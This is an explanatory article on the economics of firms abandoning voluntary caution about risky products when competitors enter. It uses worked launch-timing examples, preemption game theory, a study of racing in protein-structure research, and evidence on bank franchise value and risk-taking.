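# Why firms abandon caution about risky technology when competitors enter

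## What voluntary restraint is, and why a firm without rivals practises it

Voluntary restraint is a firm's decision to delay, limit or withhold a profitable product because of its risks when no law requires it to. Such restraint can end quickly once a competitor appears. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public in 2022 for fear of damaging its brand. According to Fortune (2023), Google then demonstrated a chatbot named Bard in February 2023, less than three months after the start-up OpenAI released ChatGPT.

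An incumbent is a firm established in the market, or able to launch the risky product, before the rival arrives. It need not be selling the product yet. An entrant is a firm that newly offers the product or credibly threatens to.

The definition excludes a firm that shelves a product because nobody would buy it, and a firm that obeys a regulator. Motive is the hardest part to check from outside, since a firm can cite safety while it waits for some other reason. Restraint can be brief, and it can occur in a crowded market. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that the company held back its Mythos model for four months.

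A disaster costs the firm money through lost sales, damages and recalls. It also hurts people whom the firm does not fully compensate, such as bystanders, or customers whose claims exceed what it can pay. A firm that cares only about profit weighs only its own losses. Managers may also care about strangers for their own sake, but the firm's own losses are enough to motivate a good deal of caution.

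### Four private reasons to wait

The economist Kenneth Arrow identified a reason for a monopolist to hold back that is unrelated to danger. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he considered an invention that would lower a monopolist's costs. The monopolist would gain only the increase in profit, because the new profit would replace the old. An outside inventor who licensed a large enough improvement to a competitive industry would collect the whole of the new profit. If the monopolist earns 60 now and would earn 100 with the invention, the invention is worth 40 to the monopolist and 100 to the outsider. Arrow called existing monopoly power a "strong disincentive" to further innovation, and economists now call the monopolist's weaker motive to innovate the replacement effect.

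Arrow's result assumes that nobody else can enter. He counted a temporary monopoly, open to newcomers with inventions of their own, as closer to competition than to monopoly. The result also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that for new products the monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate. It compares a monopolist selling both the old and the new product with an innovator whose rival sells the old one. In one version of that model, the monopolist's incentive is stronger exactly when the new product is of higher quality. The replacement effect is therefore a tendency, strongest where the new product would mostly take sales from the old.

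A firm with many products may also hold back to protect its reputation. A failure in one line can drive customers away from the others, so a bad launch could lose the firm far more than the new product could earn. Google's executives made this argument about chatbots, and Gizmodo Australia contrasted Google with smaller start-ups that had little to lose.

A court can also make a firm pay for harm to others, but only up to what the firm owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 in assets, which treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly as it would treat one that creates $30,000. The victims bear the remaining $70,000. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In his model of strict liability, where an injurer pays whenever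 it causes harm, a party with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with wealth. Under a negligence rule, where an injurer who took due care pays nothing, a party starts to take proper care at a lower level of wealth, because doing so removes the liability entirely.

Insurance does not fully close the gap, because the party with $30,000 may sensibly buy none. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that it would never otherwise bear. A rich incumbent therefore has more reason to be careful than a poor entrant making the same product. Shavell treats care as effort, and the pattern can fail when a firm pays for care in cash. The money comes partly out of assets that claimants would have taken after an accident, which makes care cheaper to the firm and can lead it to take too much. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* shows that this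 can happen where precaution lowers the chance of an accident, but not where it lowers only the size of the harm.

The remaining reason is the value of learning more before doing something irreversible. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982; published 1986) begins with a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, while waiting leaves every choice open, so the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin. The same asymmetry applies to launching a product, since a firm can withdraw a drug, for example, but cannot undo the injuries it caused.

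Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and the discount rate is 10%. Building now yields revenue with a present value of $1,100, a net gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives a 50% chance of a net gain of $850 a year from now, worth $386 today. Being able to decide later is therefore worth $86, even though building now would also be profitable. With a risky product, the firm would be waiting to learn about the hazard instead of the price.

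McDonald and Siegel calculate that a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Their formula gives this result when the discount rate is 2%, the benefits fluctuate by about 14% a year and the firm expects no growth in them. In the same case, a project whose benefits equal its cost has no net value if begun today, but is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost to a firm that can wait.

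The value of waiting depends on the opportunity still being there later. If the project above has a 4% chance each year of becoming worthless, perhaps because another innovator brings out something better, the formula's threshold falls from twice the cost to one and a half times the cost. Pindyck notes that a firm expecting a competitor in a market with room for only one may be unable to wait at all. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find that preemption, launching earlier than a firm would like so that a rival does not launch first, can eliminate the value of waiting.

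### A lone firm's best launch date

A small example combines these motives in one calculation. A firm with no rivals has a risky product that will earn 10 a year forever, after subtracting any income it takes from the firm's older products. The 10 therefore already accounts for the replacement effect. At a 10% discount rate, these earnings are worth 100 on the day of launch.

The product may cause a disaster at launch, but not later. Safety work continuously reduces the chance of disaster from 50% today to 0.5 × e^(−0.3t) after t years, where e is about 2.718. A disaster would cost the firm 400, perhaps 300 in lost business and 100 in damages.

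If the firm launches after t years, the launch is worth 100 minus 400 times the chance of disaster. Discounting that back to today gives

present value = e^(−0.1t) × (100 − 400 × 0.5e^(−0.3t)) = 100e^(−0.1t) − 200e^(−0.4t).

The best launch date is when this value stops rising. Setting the rate of change to zero gives 80e^(−0.4t) = 10e^(−0.1t), so e^(0.3t) = 8, and t = ln 8 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.9 years. By then the chance of disaster has fallen to 6.25%, an eighth of its starting level. The launch is worth 100 − 25 = 75 on the day, or 37.5 in today's money.

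| Years of safety work before launch | Chance of disaster | Value to the firm today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −100 |
| 2 | 27.4% | −8.0 |
| 4 | 15.1% | 26.7 |
| 6.9 | 6.25% | 37.5 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 33.1 |
| 15 | 0.6% | 21.8 |

At 6.9 years, the gain from further delay equals the loss. The launch is then worth 75, so delaying it costs the firm 7.5 a year at a 10% discount rate. The expected cost of a disaster is 25, and safety work is reducing it at a rate of 30% a year, a gain of 7.5 a year.

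A firm that launched as soon as the launch broke even would do so at about 2.3 years, with a 25% chance of disaster. Waiting another four and a half years cuts that risk by three-quarters, and the firm waits purely for its own profit. Waiting too long costs it fairly little. Launching at ten years loses 4.4 in present value compared with the best date, while launching at four years loses 10.8.

The same steps give a general rule that the firm launches when the chance of disaster has fallen to rV ÷ ((r + s)L). Here r is the discount rate, V is the value of the launch without a disaster, s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and L is the firm's loss from a disaster. Doubling both V and L does not change the launch date, because only their ratio matters. The example assumes that the firm knows in advance how fast the risk will fall. If the firm expected to learn something by waiting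 and could still cancel the launch, the option value would be a further reason to wait.

### The firm's date and society's

Launching at 6.9 years is best for the firm, but the best date for society may be earlier or later. Suppose a disaster also does 400 of harm to outsiders who receive no compensation. Counting that harm doubles L and delays the best date to about 9.2 years, when the risk is about 3.1%, so the lone firm, despite its caution, launches more than two years too soon.

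Waiting can also hurt users. If there is no harm to outsiders, but users would get a benefit of 10 a year beyond what they pay, society's V is 200 and its best date is about 4.6 years, so the firm withholds something useful for more than two years too long. If there is both harm to outsiders and this benefit to users, V and L both double and the firm's date matches society's, but nothing in the market ensures that the two effects balance.

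The best-known estimate of what users lose is for a legal restriction. In 1962 the US Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over testing. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year entering the US market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Based on the earlier years, he predicted that about 41 a year would have appeared without the law, and he estimated patients' lost benefits at $300 million to $400 million a year. After allowing for money saved on useless drugs and for higher prices, he likened the law to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

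Peltzman's prediction comes from a regression on only 15 yearly observations, though a comparison with Britain is consistent with it: the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and about half as many in 1966–71. The estimate bears on voluntary restraint only indirectly, because it measures drugs that never appeared, not drugs that appeared late, and Peltzman left the law's effect on safety to a separate study. But the kind of loss is the same, since a patient who goes without a useful drug is no better off when the maker, rather than the law, withholds it.

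People who cannot get a product may also turn to something worse. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that a full assessment of drug regulation must include the potentially unsafe and ineffective treatments that patients use while they wait for approval. He also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the wider economy. Judging whether a firm's restraint is prudent therefore requires estimating what its would-be customers do in the meantime.

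### Three readings of abandoned caution

Suppose the firm in the example is three years into its safety work when a rival appears, and it launches immediately. An observer could not tell why from the launch alone.

One possible explanation is competitive pressure. The firm still believes the chance of disaster at year three is about 20%, and launching then is worth 18.7 to it. Also valued at year three, the plan to wait until year 6.9 was worth 50.6 if no rival was coming. The firm would abandon that plan and launch at year three only if the rival had reduced the value of waiting.

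Or the firm may have learned that the risk was smaller than it feared. If new evidence shows that the true chance of disaster is a quarter of what the firm had assumed, the risk at year three is about 5%, below the 6.25% at which a firm with no rival would launch. Dropping the caution is then correct by the firm's own earlier standard, and the entrant matters only as a source of information, for instance because its customers have used a similar product without injury.

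On the least flattering reading, the firm's caution was commercial convenience all along. Suppose the firm has an older product earning 8 a year that the new one would displace. The launch now adds only 2 a year, worth 20, and the best launch date moves from year 6.9 to year 12.3. At year eight the chance of disaster is about 4.5%, and without the older product the firm would have launched a year earlier. If it still cites safety at year eight, safety is no longer its real reason for waiting. When an entrant would take the older product's income anyway, the firm loses its reason to hold back and declares the new product ready. By the definition above, the later part of that delay was never voluntary restraint, though the earlier part may have been, which is one reason motives are hard to sort out in practice.

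Internal risk assessments from before and after the rival appeared are probably the most useful evidence. If the firm gave in to pressure, its estimate of the risk stays the same while it shortens the tests or moves the threshold for approval. If it learned something, it should have revised its estimate before deciding to launch, citing specific new data, and it should stay cautious about other products on which the data have not improved. If its caution was a convenience, the files are likely to contain little safety work from the waiting period, or a risk estimate that nobody had updated for years. The firm's stated concern for safety also looks selective if it released equally risky products that did not threaten its existing sales.

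The timing of a firm's response can rule out learning as the explanation. A rival's announcement threatens the firm's profits but does not show how the product behaves in use, so a firm that speeds up on the announcement, before any customer has tried the product, has learned little about the hazard from its rival. The remaining explanations are pressure and convenience, and the size of the income at stake in the older product helps to choose between them.

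A competitor's exit can help show why a firm abandoned caution. If the entrant goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, a firm that had been under competitive pressure has reason to slow its next release again, and one protecting an older product has reason to raise safety concerns again. A firm that had truly learned that the product was safe has no reason to change course. An accident at the entrant is different because it also provides evidence about the hazard, so even a firm that had acted on good evidence should stop and reassess.

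## How the threat of a rival brings the launch forward

A firm with no rivals can wait until the risk has fallen without losing its market. Once another firm could launch the same product, each month of safety work increases the chance that the rival launches first. Economists analyse this as a timing game, in which each player decides only when to make a single irreversible move.

The outcome depends on the value of leading and the value of following. The value of leading is what a firm expects to earn if it launches first on a given date. The value of following is what it expects to earn if its rival launches first on that date and it responds as well as it can. A market has a first-mover advantage when leading is worth more, and a second-mover advantage when following is worth more. The same market can have a second-mover advantage early on, while the product is still dangerous, and a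 first-mover advantage later.

### Two firms and one risky product

Now a second, identical firm enters the running example. The market is still worth 100 on the day of launch, but the leader takes 80 of it and the follower 20. Only the leader risks a disaster, which would cost it 400, and that risk falls over time as before. The follower watches what happens to the leader, then launches safely right after it. The example assumes that a disaster at the leader does not harm the follower, though in practice some disasters damage a whole industry.

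If the first launch comes after t years, the two values in today's money are

value of leading = e^(−0.1t) × (80 − 200e^(−0.3t))

value of following = e^(−0.1t) × 20.

| Year of first launch | Value of leading | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.0 | 14.8 |
| 4.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 25.8 | 11.0 |
| 7.7 | 27.8 | 9.3 |

Suppose firm A plans to lead at year 7.7, when leading is worth most. Firm B would get 9.3 by following, but almost 27.8 by launching a few weeks before A. A can foresee this and plan to launch before B, but B can foresee that too. The planned launch keeps moving earlier until year 4.0, when leading and following are both worth 13.4. Any earlier, a firm would rather let its rival go first. Both firms can work this out without announcing any dates, so one of them launches at year 4.0 with a 15% chance of disaster, whereas a firm without a rival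 would have waited until year 6.9, when the chance is 6.25%.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption has this effect between two firms. The firms race until leading is worth no more than following, a result economists call rent equalization. In the example, the leader's share of the market is worth 60 more than the follower's, but its expected loss from a disaster is also 60 (15% of 400), so the risk taken in the race cancels the whole first-mover advantage. The two firms together are worth 26.8, compared with 37.5 for a lone firm.

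If safety work reduced the risk twice as fast, at 60% a year, the lone firm would launch with a risk of about 3.6% instead of 6.25%. The racing firms would still launch at 15%, because at that level the extra market share makes up for the extra risk, but they would do so at year 2.0 instead of year 4.0.

How far the launch moves depends on how the firms divide the market. Smirnov and Wait (2018), in *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, give a rule for two identical firms: the first launch comes on the date when the smaller of the two values is highest. In the example, this rule gives the following dates.

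| Leader's share of the market | First launch (year) | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 20% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 15% | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 70% | 5.4 | 10% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 62.5% | 6.9 | 6.25% | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 60% | 7.7 | 5% | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 50% | 9.2 | 3.1% | 14.9 | 19.8 |

If the winner takes everything, competition brings the launch forward to the date at which it only breaks even, and neither firm makes a profit. A rival's entry brings the launch forward only if the leader's share is above 62.5%. At exactly 62.5%, a firm that launches first on the date a lone firm would choose gets 62.5 minus an expected disaster cost of 25, or 37.5. The follower also gets 37.5, so neither firm gains by launching sooner.

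When the leader's share is below about 57%, launching first is worth less than following, even at the leader's best date. With an equal split, the firm that goes first gets 14.9 and its rival gets 19.8, so each would rather wait for the other to find out whether the product is safe. The rule puts the first launch at year 9.2, more than two years after a lone firm would have launched, and in practice a standoff could last longer. De Havilland's Comet was the first jet airliner in service, but its accidents left the market to its followers.

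A follower may also gain if the leader has a disaster. If all the leader's customers then moved to the follower, and the leader's share was 80%, the race would stop at a risk of 12.5%, at about year 4.6. The share a leader can keep depends on the product. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) uses the example of Apple and Samsung. The first to launch a handset may win loyal customers and a network of related products, while the one that waits may offer a better phone at a lower cost.

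### Fixed dates and dates that can change

The undercutting depends on each firm being able to react. In 1981 the economist Jennifer Reinganum studied firms that choose their adoption dates at the start and cannot change them. Two identical firms then adopt a new technology at different times, and the one that adopts earlier earns more. The later firm would gain little by undercutting, because it would pay the higher cost of moving very early and have the market to itself only briefly before its rival adopted on its fixed date. Smirnov and Wait point out that firms that cannot see each other's moves are in the same position.

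In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms can watch each other and respond. Once one firm adopts, the other drops its planned date and waits until adopting second is worth the cost. The first firm therefore has the technology to itself for a long time, which gives each firm a reason to adopt before its rival. The ability to respond would help a firm if its rival lacked it, but it lowers both firms' profits when both have it.

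The same freedom can also hold a race back. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) describes the two cases that Fudenberg and Tirole found for a technology whose cost falls over time. If a preempted firm would respond slowly, the firms race and one adopts too early. If it would respond quickly, the leader has little time alone and gains little from preemption. Both firms may then do better by waiting until the technology is cheap and adopting it together. This is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by adopting earlier when the other would soon follow. The early race is also an equilibrium, so the firms need not choose the better outcome, although Fudenberg and Tirole argue that they would.

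This suggests that firms have less reason to rush a risky product when any lead would be short. If a rival can match a launch within weeks, a firm gains little by releasing an unfinished product first. But this holds only if the rival can follow at a profit and each firm believes the other is waiting for the same reason.

Fudenberg and Tirole show that rent equalization, a result for two firms, does not extend to markets with more. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) find that with three or more firms, several can launch at the same moment. If being second is much better than being third, firms compete hard for second place and the second launch comes early. Launching even earlier to have the market alone for a while may then cost more than it brings in, so the first two firms launch together.

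Other economists had seen one firm's adoption of a technology speed up adoption by others, for example among banks installing cash machines, and had taken this as a sign that the firms were learning from each other. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model, firms learn nothing from each other and still launch together. A cluster of launches is therefore weak evidence that the firms had all become convinced the product was safe.

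### When the incumbent has more to lose

Firms in a race are seldom identical. Arrow derived the replacement effect by assuming that no other firm could enter. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens when an entrant could get the invention instead. The monopolist in Arrow's example earns 60 now and would earn 100 with the invention. Suppose that if the entrant gets it, the monopolist's profit falls to 25 and the entrant earns 45. The invention is now worth 75 to the monopolist (100 minus 25) and only 45 to the entrant.

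Competition usually lowers the total profit in a market, so a monopolist has more to lose from a rival's entry than the rival has to gain. The monopolist's incentive to get the invention first is strongest when it can be sure of doing so by outspending the entrant. If success is uncertain, the replacement effect weakens this incentive, because the monopolist keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds.

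When a firm becomes more eager to lead, this affects who launches first more than when the launch happens. In these models, as Hendricks describes them, one firm adopts preemptively as soon as it would be profitable for its rival to do so. Suppose the incumbent in the running example would also lose 20 of sales in its other products if the entrant led, so that following is worth nothing to it. The incumbent would then be willing to lead from about year 3.1, at a risk of 20%. But the entrant is not willing to lead before year 4.0, so the incumbent can wait until just before then and still be first.

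The more cautious firm also sets the date when the entrant is the less cautious of the two. Suppose the incumbent is as in the original example, and the entrant has so few assets that a disaster would cost it only 200. The entrant would be willing to lead from year 1.7, at a risk of 30%. But it gains by waiting until the incumbent is almost willing to lead, so it launches just before year 4.0, at a risk of 15%. If the same entrant faces the incumbent that has other products to protect, the launch moves to year 3.1 and the risk rises to 20%. A reckless entrant therefore reduces caution most when the incumbent also has strong reasons to be first.

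An industry leader may also choose not to race, preferring to let a rival innovate and then benefit from the result. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1987 that when a follower can imitate or license the innovation, the strongest firm need not be the one that innovates. Katz and Shapiro call the date a firm would choose without any threat of entry its stand-alone date.

Smirnov and Wait (2018) found that differences between firms can also bring the launch forward. In their model, firms can launch an inferior technology early or wait for a better one. A firm that would prefer to wait may expect its rival to launch before the better version is ready. It then launches the inferior version before the rival would have, to keep the rival from leading. As a result, the market gets a worse product too soon.

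### Rivals a firm cannot see

So far each firm has known exactly what the other could do, but often a firm knows only that someone may be working on the same thing. The running example gives a rough idea of the effect. The lone firm would have the whole market if it launched first, but now an unseen rival may launch at any moment and leave it nothing. The firm should add the yearly chance of this to its discount rate. With a 10% chance a year, it launches when the risk of disaster has fallen to 10%, at about year 5.4. With a 30% chance, it launches at a risk of about 14%, at year 4.2. An unseen rival therefore reduces the firm's caution, but by much less than a visible rival, which would bring the launch forward to year 2.3 in a winner-take-all market.

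That calculation takes the rival's chance of launching as given. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) derives it from the rival's choices. In its model, each firm's innovation improves by random steps that only that firm can see, and each firm stops and files for a patent once its innovation is good enough. Races in this model last longer on average when progress is secret than when it is public. Even when both firms can see that neither has made much progress, each fears that the other will stop first, so both become willing to stop at lower and lower quality. Secrecy interrupts this reasoning because neither firm knows whether its rival is close to stopping.

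The protection weakens as the race goes on, because each firm increasingly fears that the other is about to finish and becomes willing to launch a worse product. However, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, find that the pressure does not rise steadily when a firm is unsure whether it has a rival, perhaps because a long silence is some evidence that it has none. In their model, too, uncertainty tends to preserve some of the profit that an open race would destroy.

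Even a small doubt about whether a rival can go first can delay a launch considerably. Hendricks supposes that each firm thinks its rival may be an imitator, a firm that can copy but never go first. A firm that is able to lead then has a reason to hold back and pass for an imitator, because a rival that believes this will wait too. In a simplified version, the values of leading and following both rise steadily with time. If the value of leading grows only slightly faster, his formula implies that a 1% chance of facing an imitator can keep both firms waiting for 63% of the period in which they would otherwise have raced. If it grows twice as fast, the same chance keeps them waiting for only 10% of the period.

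In support, Hendricks cites an experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey on the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and collect the larger share of a sum of money, or pass and let the sum grow. Theory predicts that the first player ends the game at once, for the same reason that firms undercut each other's dates. The first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results well by assuming that players saw a small chance of facing an opponent who would always pass.

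### A measured test: the race to publish protein structures

Economists have found signs of preemption in real markets. Smirnov and Wait cite a study of American drive-in cinemas in which the incentive to preempt a rival was greatest in mid-sized towns, where early entry could affect how many cinemas the town ended up with. Researchers cannot tell from entry dates alone whether rushing made the product worse. To find out, they need many similar projects, a record of how long each one took and an impartial measure of how well it turned out.

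Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found all three in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the atoms to the result. It then deposits the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive computes or checks several quality scores, so authors cannot inflate them. These scores include how fine the detail is and how well the model predicts data that the team set aside. The archive also records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure.

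The study's theory is close to the timing game above. It extends the model in *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017), in which researchers make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop an idea before publishing. Hill and Stein add the choice of which projects to start. Important projects attract more teams, so scientists working on them have more reason to fear a rival and will publish sooner. Their model therefore predicts that the most important projects will be the worst executed.

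They tested this on 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. To measure importance, they used facts known before the work began, such as the organism the structure came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The important ones were about 60% more likely to be part of a race in which a second team was already close to finishing. Structures typically took 1.8 years to complete, but teams finished the important ones about two and a half months sooner than the less important ones, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

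Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were harder to work with by adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecule, which reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap shrank by about a quarter, so careless scientists choosing important proteins cannot explain most of it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

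Hill and Stein's strongest evidence comes from scientists with less reason to race. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. On unimportant proteins, the two groups produced work of similar quality. As importance rose, quality fell much faster among the scientists who competed for priority. They also worked faster on important proteins, while the structural-genomics groups took slightly longer. Taking the difference between the two groups as the effect of competition, Hill and Stein estimate that it makes teams finish important structures more than four months sooner and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They regard this as a lower bound, since the structural-genomics groups may also have cared somewhat about being first.

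In one experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told they were probably alone expected to take 17. The first group also planned about 3% fewer quality checks on an index of six. The drop was larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the expected time in every field covered, from ecology to social psychology. Respondents in both studies were describing imagined projects, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed the wider survey.

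The lost quality matters because designing a drug to fit a protein requires a fairly detailed structure, and about 35% of the structures from the competitive scientists fall short of the usual standard for detail. Other teams eventually repair most of the damage, but an improved version takes 3.1 years to appear on average and usually requires starting again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The range is wide because it is uncertain what a structure costs and which later structures count as repairs.

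The study has weaknesses as evidence about firms. It records time only after a team has its crystal, though growing the crystal can be the longest step. Hill and Stein could count actual races but could not observe how much each scientist feared one. A scientist who publishes a poor structure injures nobody and does not face the kind of loss that made the lone firm cautious, so a company with much to lose might rush less. The study does establish that a rival can make people hurry and do worse work than they would have done with more time.

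In a separate study of the same field, Hill and Stein found that papers from teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, according to a summary by Kellogg Insight (2025). Scientists expected to lose 59%, according to iSchools, which quotes the same article. If citations were the whole reward, the winner would receive about 56% of the total under the actual penalty and about 71% under the expected one. For the two firms in the running example, a 56% share would lead to a launch near year 8.9, and a 71% share to one near year 5.2. Competitors who overestimate the first-mover advantage can therefore start a race that the actual advantage would not justify.

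Structural biologists once had a custom for preventing these races. After scientists announced that they had crystallised a protein, others left them to solve it. This ended the competition when further work would mostly improve quality, and Hill and Stein's model implies that the first to crystallise the protein would then take as long as was best for science. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

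## How competition shrinks what a firm stands to lose

A rival can make a firm less careful even when the two aren't racing to launch. Firms are cautious partly because a ruinous disaster would end the profits they expect in later years. Economists call these future profits the firm's franchise value, or its charter value in banking. A competitor that takes customers or forces prices down reduces that value, so the firm has less reason to be careful.

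Suppose a risky choice would bring a firm an extra gain G but has a probability p of ruining it, and the firm's franchise value is F. A firm that cares only about profit takes the risk when

G > p × F.

A firm with a franchise value of 300 refuses a gamble that offers a gain of 20 and a 10% chance of ruin, because its expected loss is 30. Once competition has cut the franchise value to 150, the expected loss is 15 and the firm accepts the same gamble.

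In the running example, a disaster would cost the lone firm 400, with 300 in lost business and 100 in damages. Suppose new competitors enter the markets for its older products, leaving it only 100 of business to lose. Even though nobody else is developing the risky product, the firm now launches at year 4.6 with a 12.5% chance of disaster, instead of at year 6.9 with a 6.25% chance.

Competition can also reduce the firm's gain from launching. If entry halves both the value of the launch and the business at stake, while damages stay at 100, the firm waits until year 7.7 to launch, when the risk is 5%. Entry weakens caution in this way only if it reduces the firm's possible loss by a larger proportion than its possible gain.

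### Banks that gamble with deposits

Economists have studied franchise value mostly in banks, which can easily take more risk and can leave others with much of the loss. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that collects insured deposits and then chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble pays more if it succeeds but less on average. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank and the insurer repays the depositors.

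Suppose that for every $100 of deposits, prudent loans earn $8 a year. The gamble has a 90% chance of earning $12 and a 10% chance of losing $50, so it earns $5.80 on average. A dollar of profit next year is worth 90 cents to the bank today. The table shows what happens when competition for savers raises the interest rate on deposits from 4% to 5%.

| Per $100 of deposits | 4% rate | 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
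| Yearly profit from prudent loans | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Expected profit this year from gambling | $7.20 | $6.30 |
| Extra gain from gambling | $3.20 | $3.30 |
| Franchise value | $36.00 | $27.00 |
| Expected loss of franchise value (10%) | $3.60 | $2.70 |
| Better choice for the bank | Prudent loans | Gamble |

A bank switches from prudence to gambling when the deposit rate reaches 4.4%. The higher rate cuts its franchise value by a quarter but hardly changes the gain from gambling, because a bank whose gamble fails does not pay its depositors. A gambling bank also earns more this year on each extra deposit than a prudent one, so it has more reason to bid for deposits, which raises the rate further. Hellmann and colleagues prove that once competition is strong enough, every bank gambles in the only symmetric equilibrium.

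The usual remedy is to make the bank's owners put up more of their own money. In the model, the owners then lose more if a gamble fails, but their capital is expensive, so the bank's future profits and franchise value fall. If the bank gives enough weight to the future, the fall in franchise value outweighs the effect of the owners' larger stake, and the requirement makes gambling more attractive.

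### Did competition make real banks riskier?

American deposit insurance charged banks a fixed rate regardless of risk, which rewarded risk-taking from the start. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had by then eroded charter values, leading banks to choose riskier assets and hold less capital. The 1988 working paper of the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found that reforms that increased competition were associated with lower franchise values and more bank failures.

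Later studies did not always agree. *Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) lists two studies whose results changed with the years they covered and one whose results for well-capitalised banks did not fit the theory. Part of the trouble is that researchers often estimate franchise value from the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value. Market value also includes what the insurance guarantee is worth to shareholders, which is highest for risky banks.

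Gan used the collapse of the Texas property market in the mid-1980s to test whether firms with less to lose take more risk. The collapse wiped out the current profits of the state's thrifts, institutions that specialise in home loans, and left them with only their franchise value, the worth of their future profits, to protect. Theory predicts that a thrift with good prospects will then play safe and one with poor prospects will gamble. From 1984 to 1987, direct investment in property, a risky use of a thrift's money, rose from 0.96% to 2.28% of assets at the average Texas thrift, but only from 0.24% to 0.33% elsewhere in the country. Among thrifts in Texas cities, those in markets with fewer competitors had higher franchise values, and thrifts with low franchise values were more likely to increase their property investments or fail. The result was weaker when Gan measured risk by deposits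 bought through brokers. Texas thrifts also had unusually wide legal freedom, and examiners did not visit most of them between 1983 and 1985, so little besides franchise value restrained them.

Stronger evidence comes from the nineteenth century, when the United States had no deposit insurance and no central bank. The founders of a national bank had to raise twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. The rule applied only to new banks, so when a census showed that a town had passed 6,000, opening a bank there became harder, but the requirement for existing banks stayed the same. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compared towns just above and below that threshold.

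Over the following decade, the towns above the line gained 0.25 to 0.3 fewer new national banks each, in markets that mostly had only one or two. Incumbents' lending there grew by 13 to 15 percentage points less, when average growth was about 27%. They held more equity relative to their assets, and their failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower, which is a very large gap given that only about 4% of banks failed. Incumbents behaved this way even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same, and lending growth slowed soon after the census appeared, so the threat of entry was apparently enough to change how much risk they took.

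The extra lending also had benefits, since towns with easier entry had higher farm output per person. *A comment on "Effects of Banking Competition"* (2024) reproduced the original results and found them mostly stable, though sometimes sensitive to the choice of sample and control variables.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) present the main theoretical challenge in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, and describe the evidence as "mixed". The standard models include competition for deposits but not for borrowers. A bank with little competition charges borrowers more, and higher interest gives a business a reason to choose riskier projects, because it keeps the profit if they succeed and can default if they fail. More competition lowers loan rates and so makes borrowers safer.

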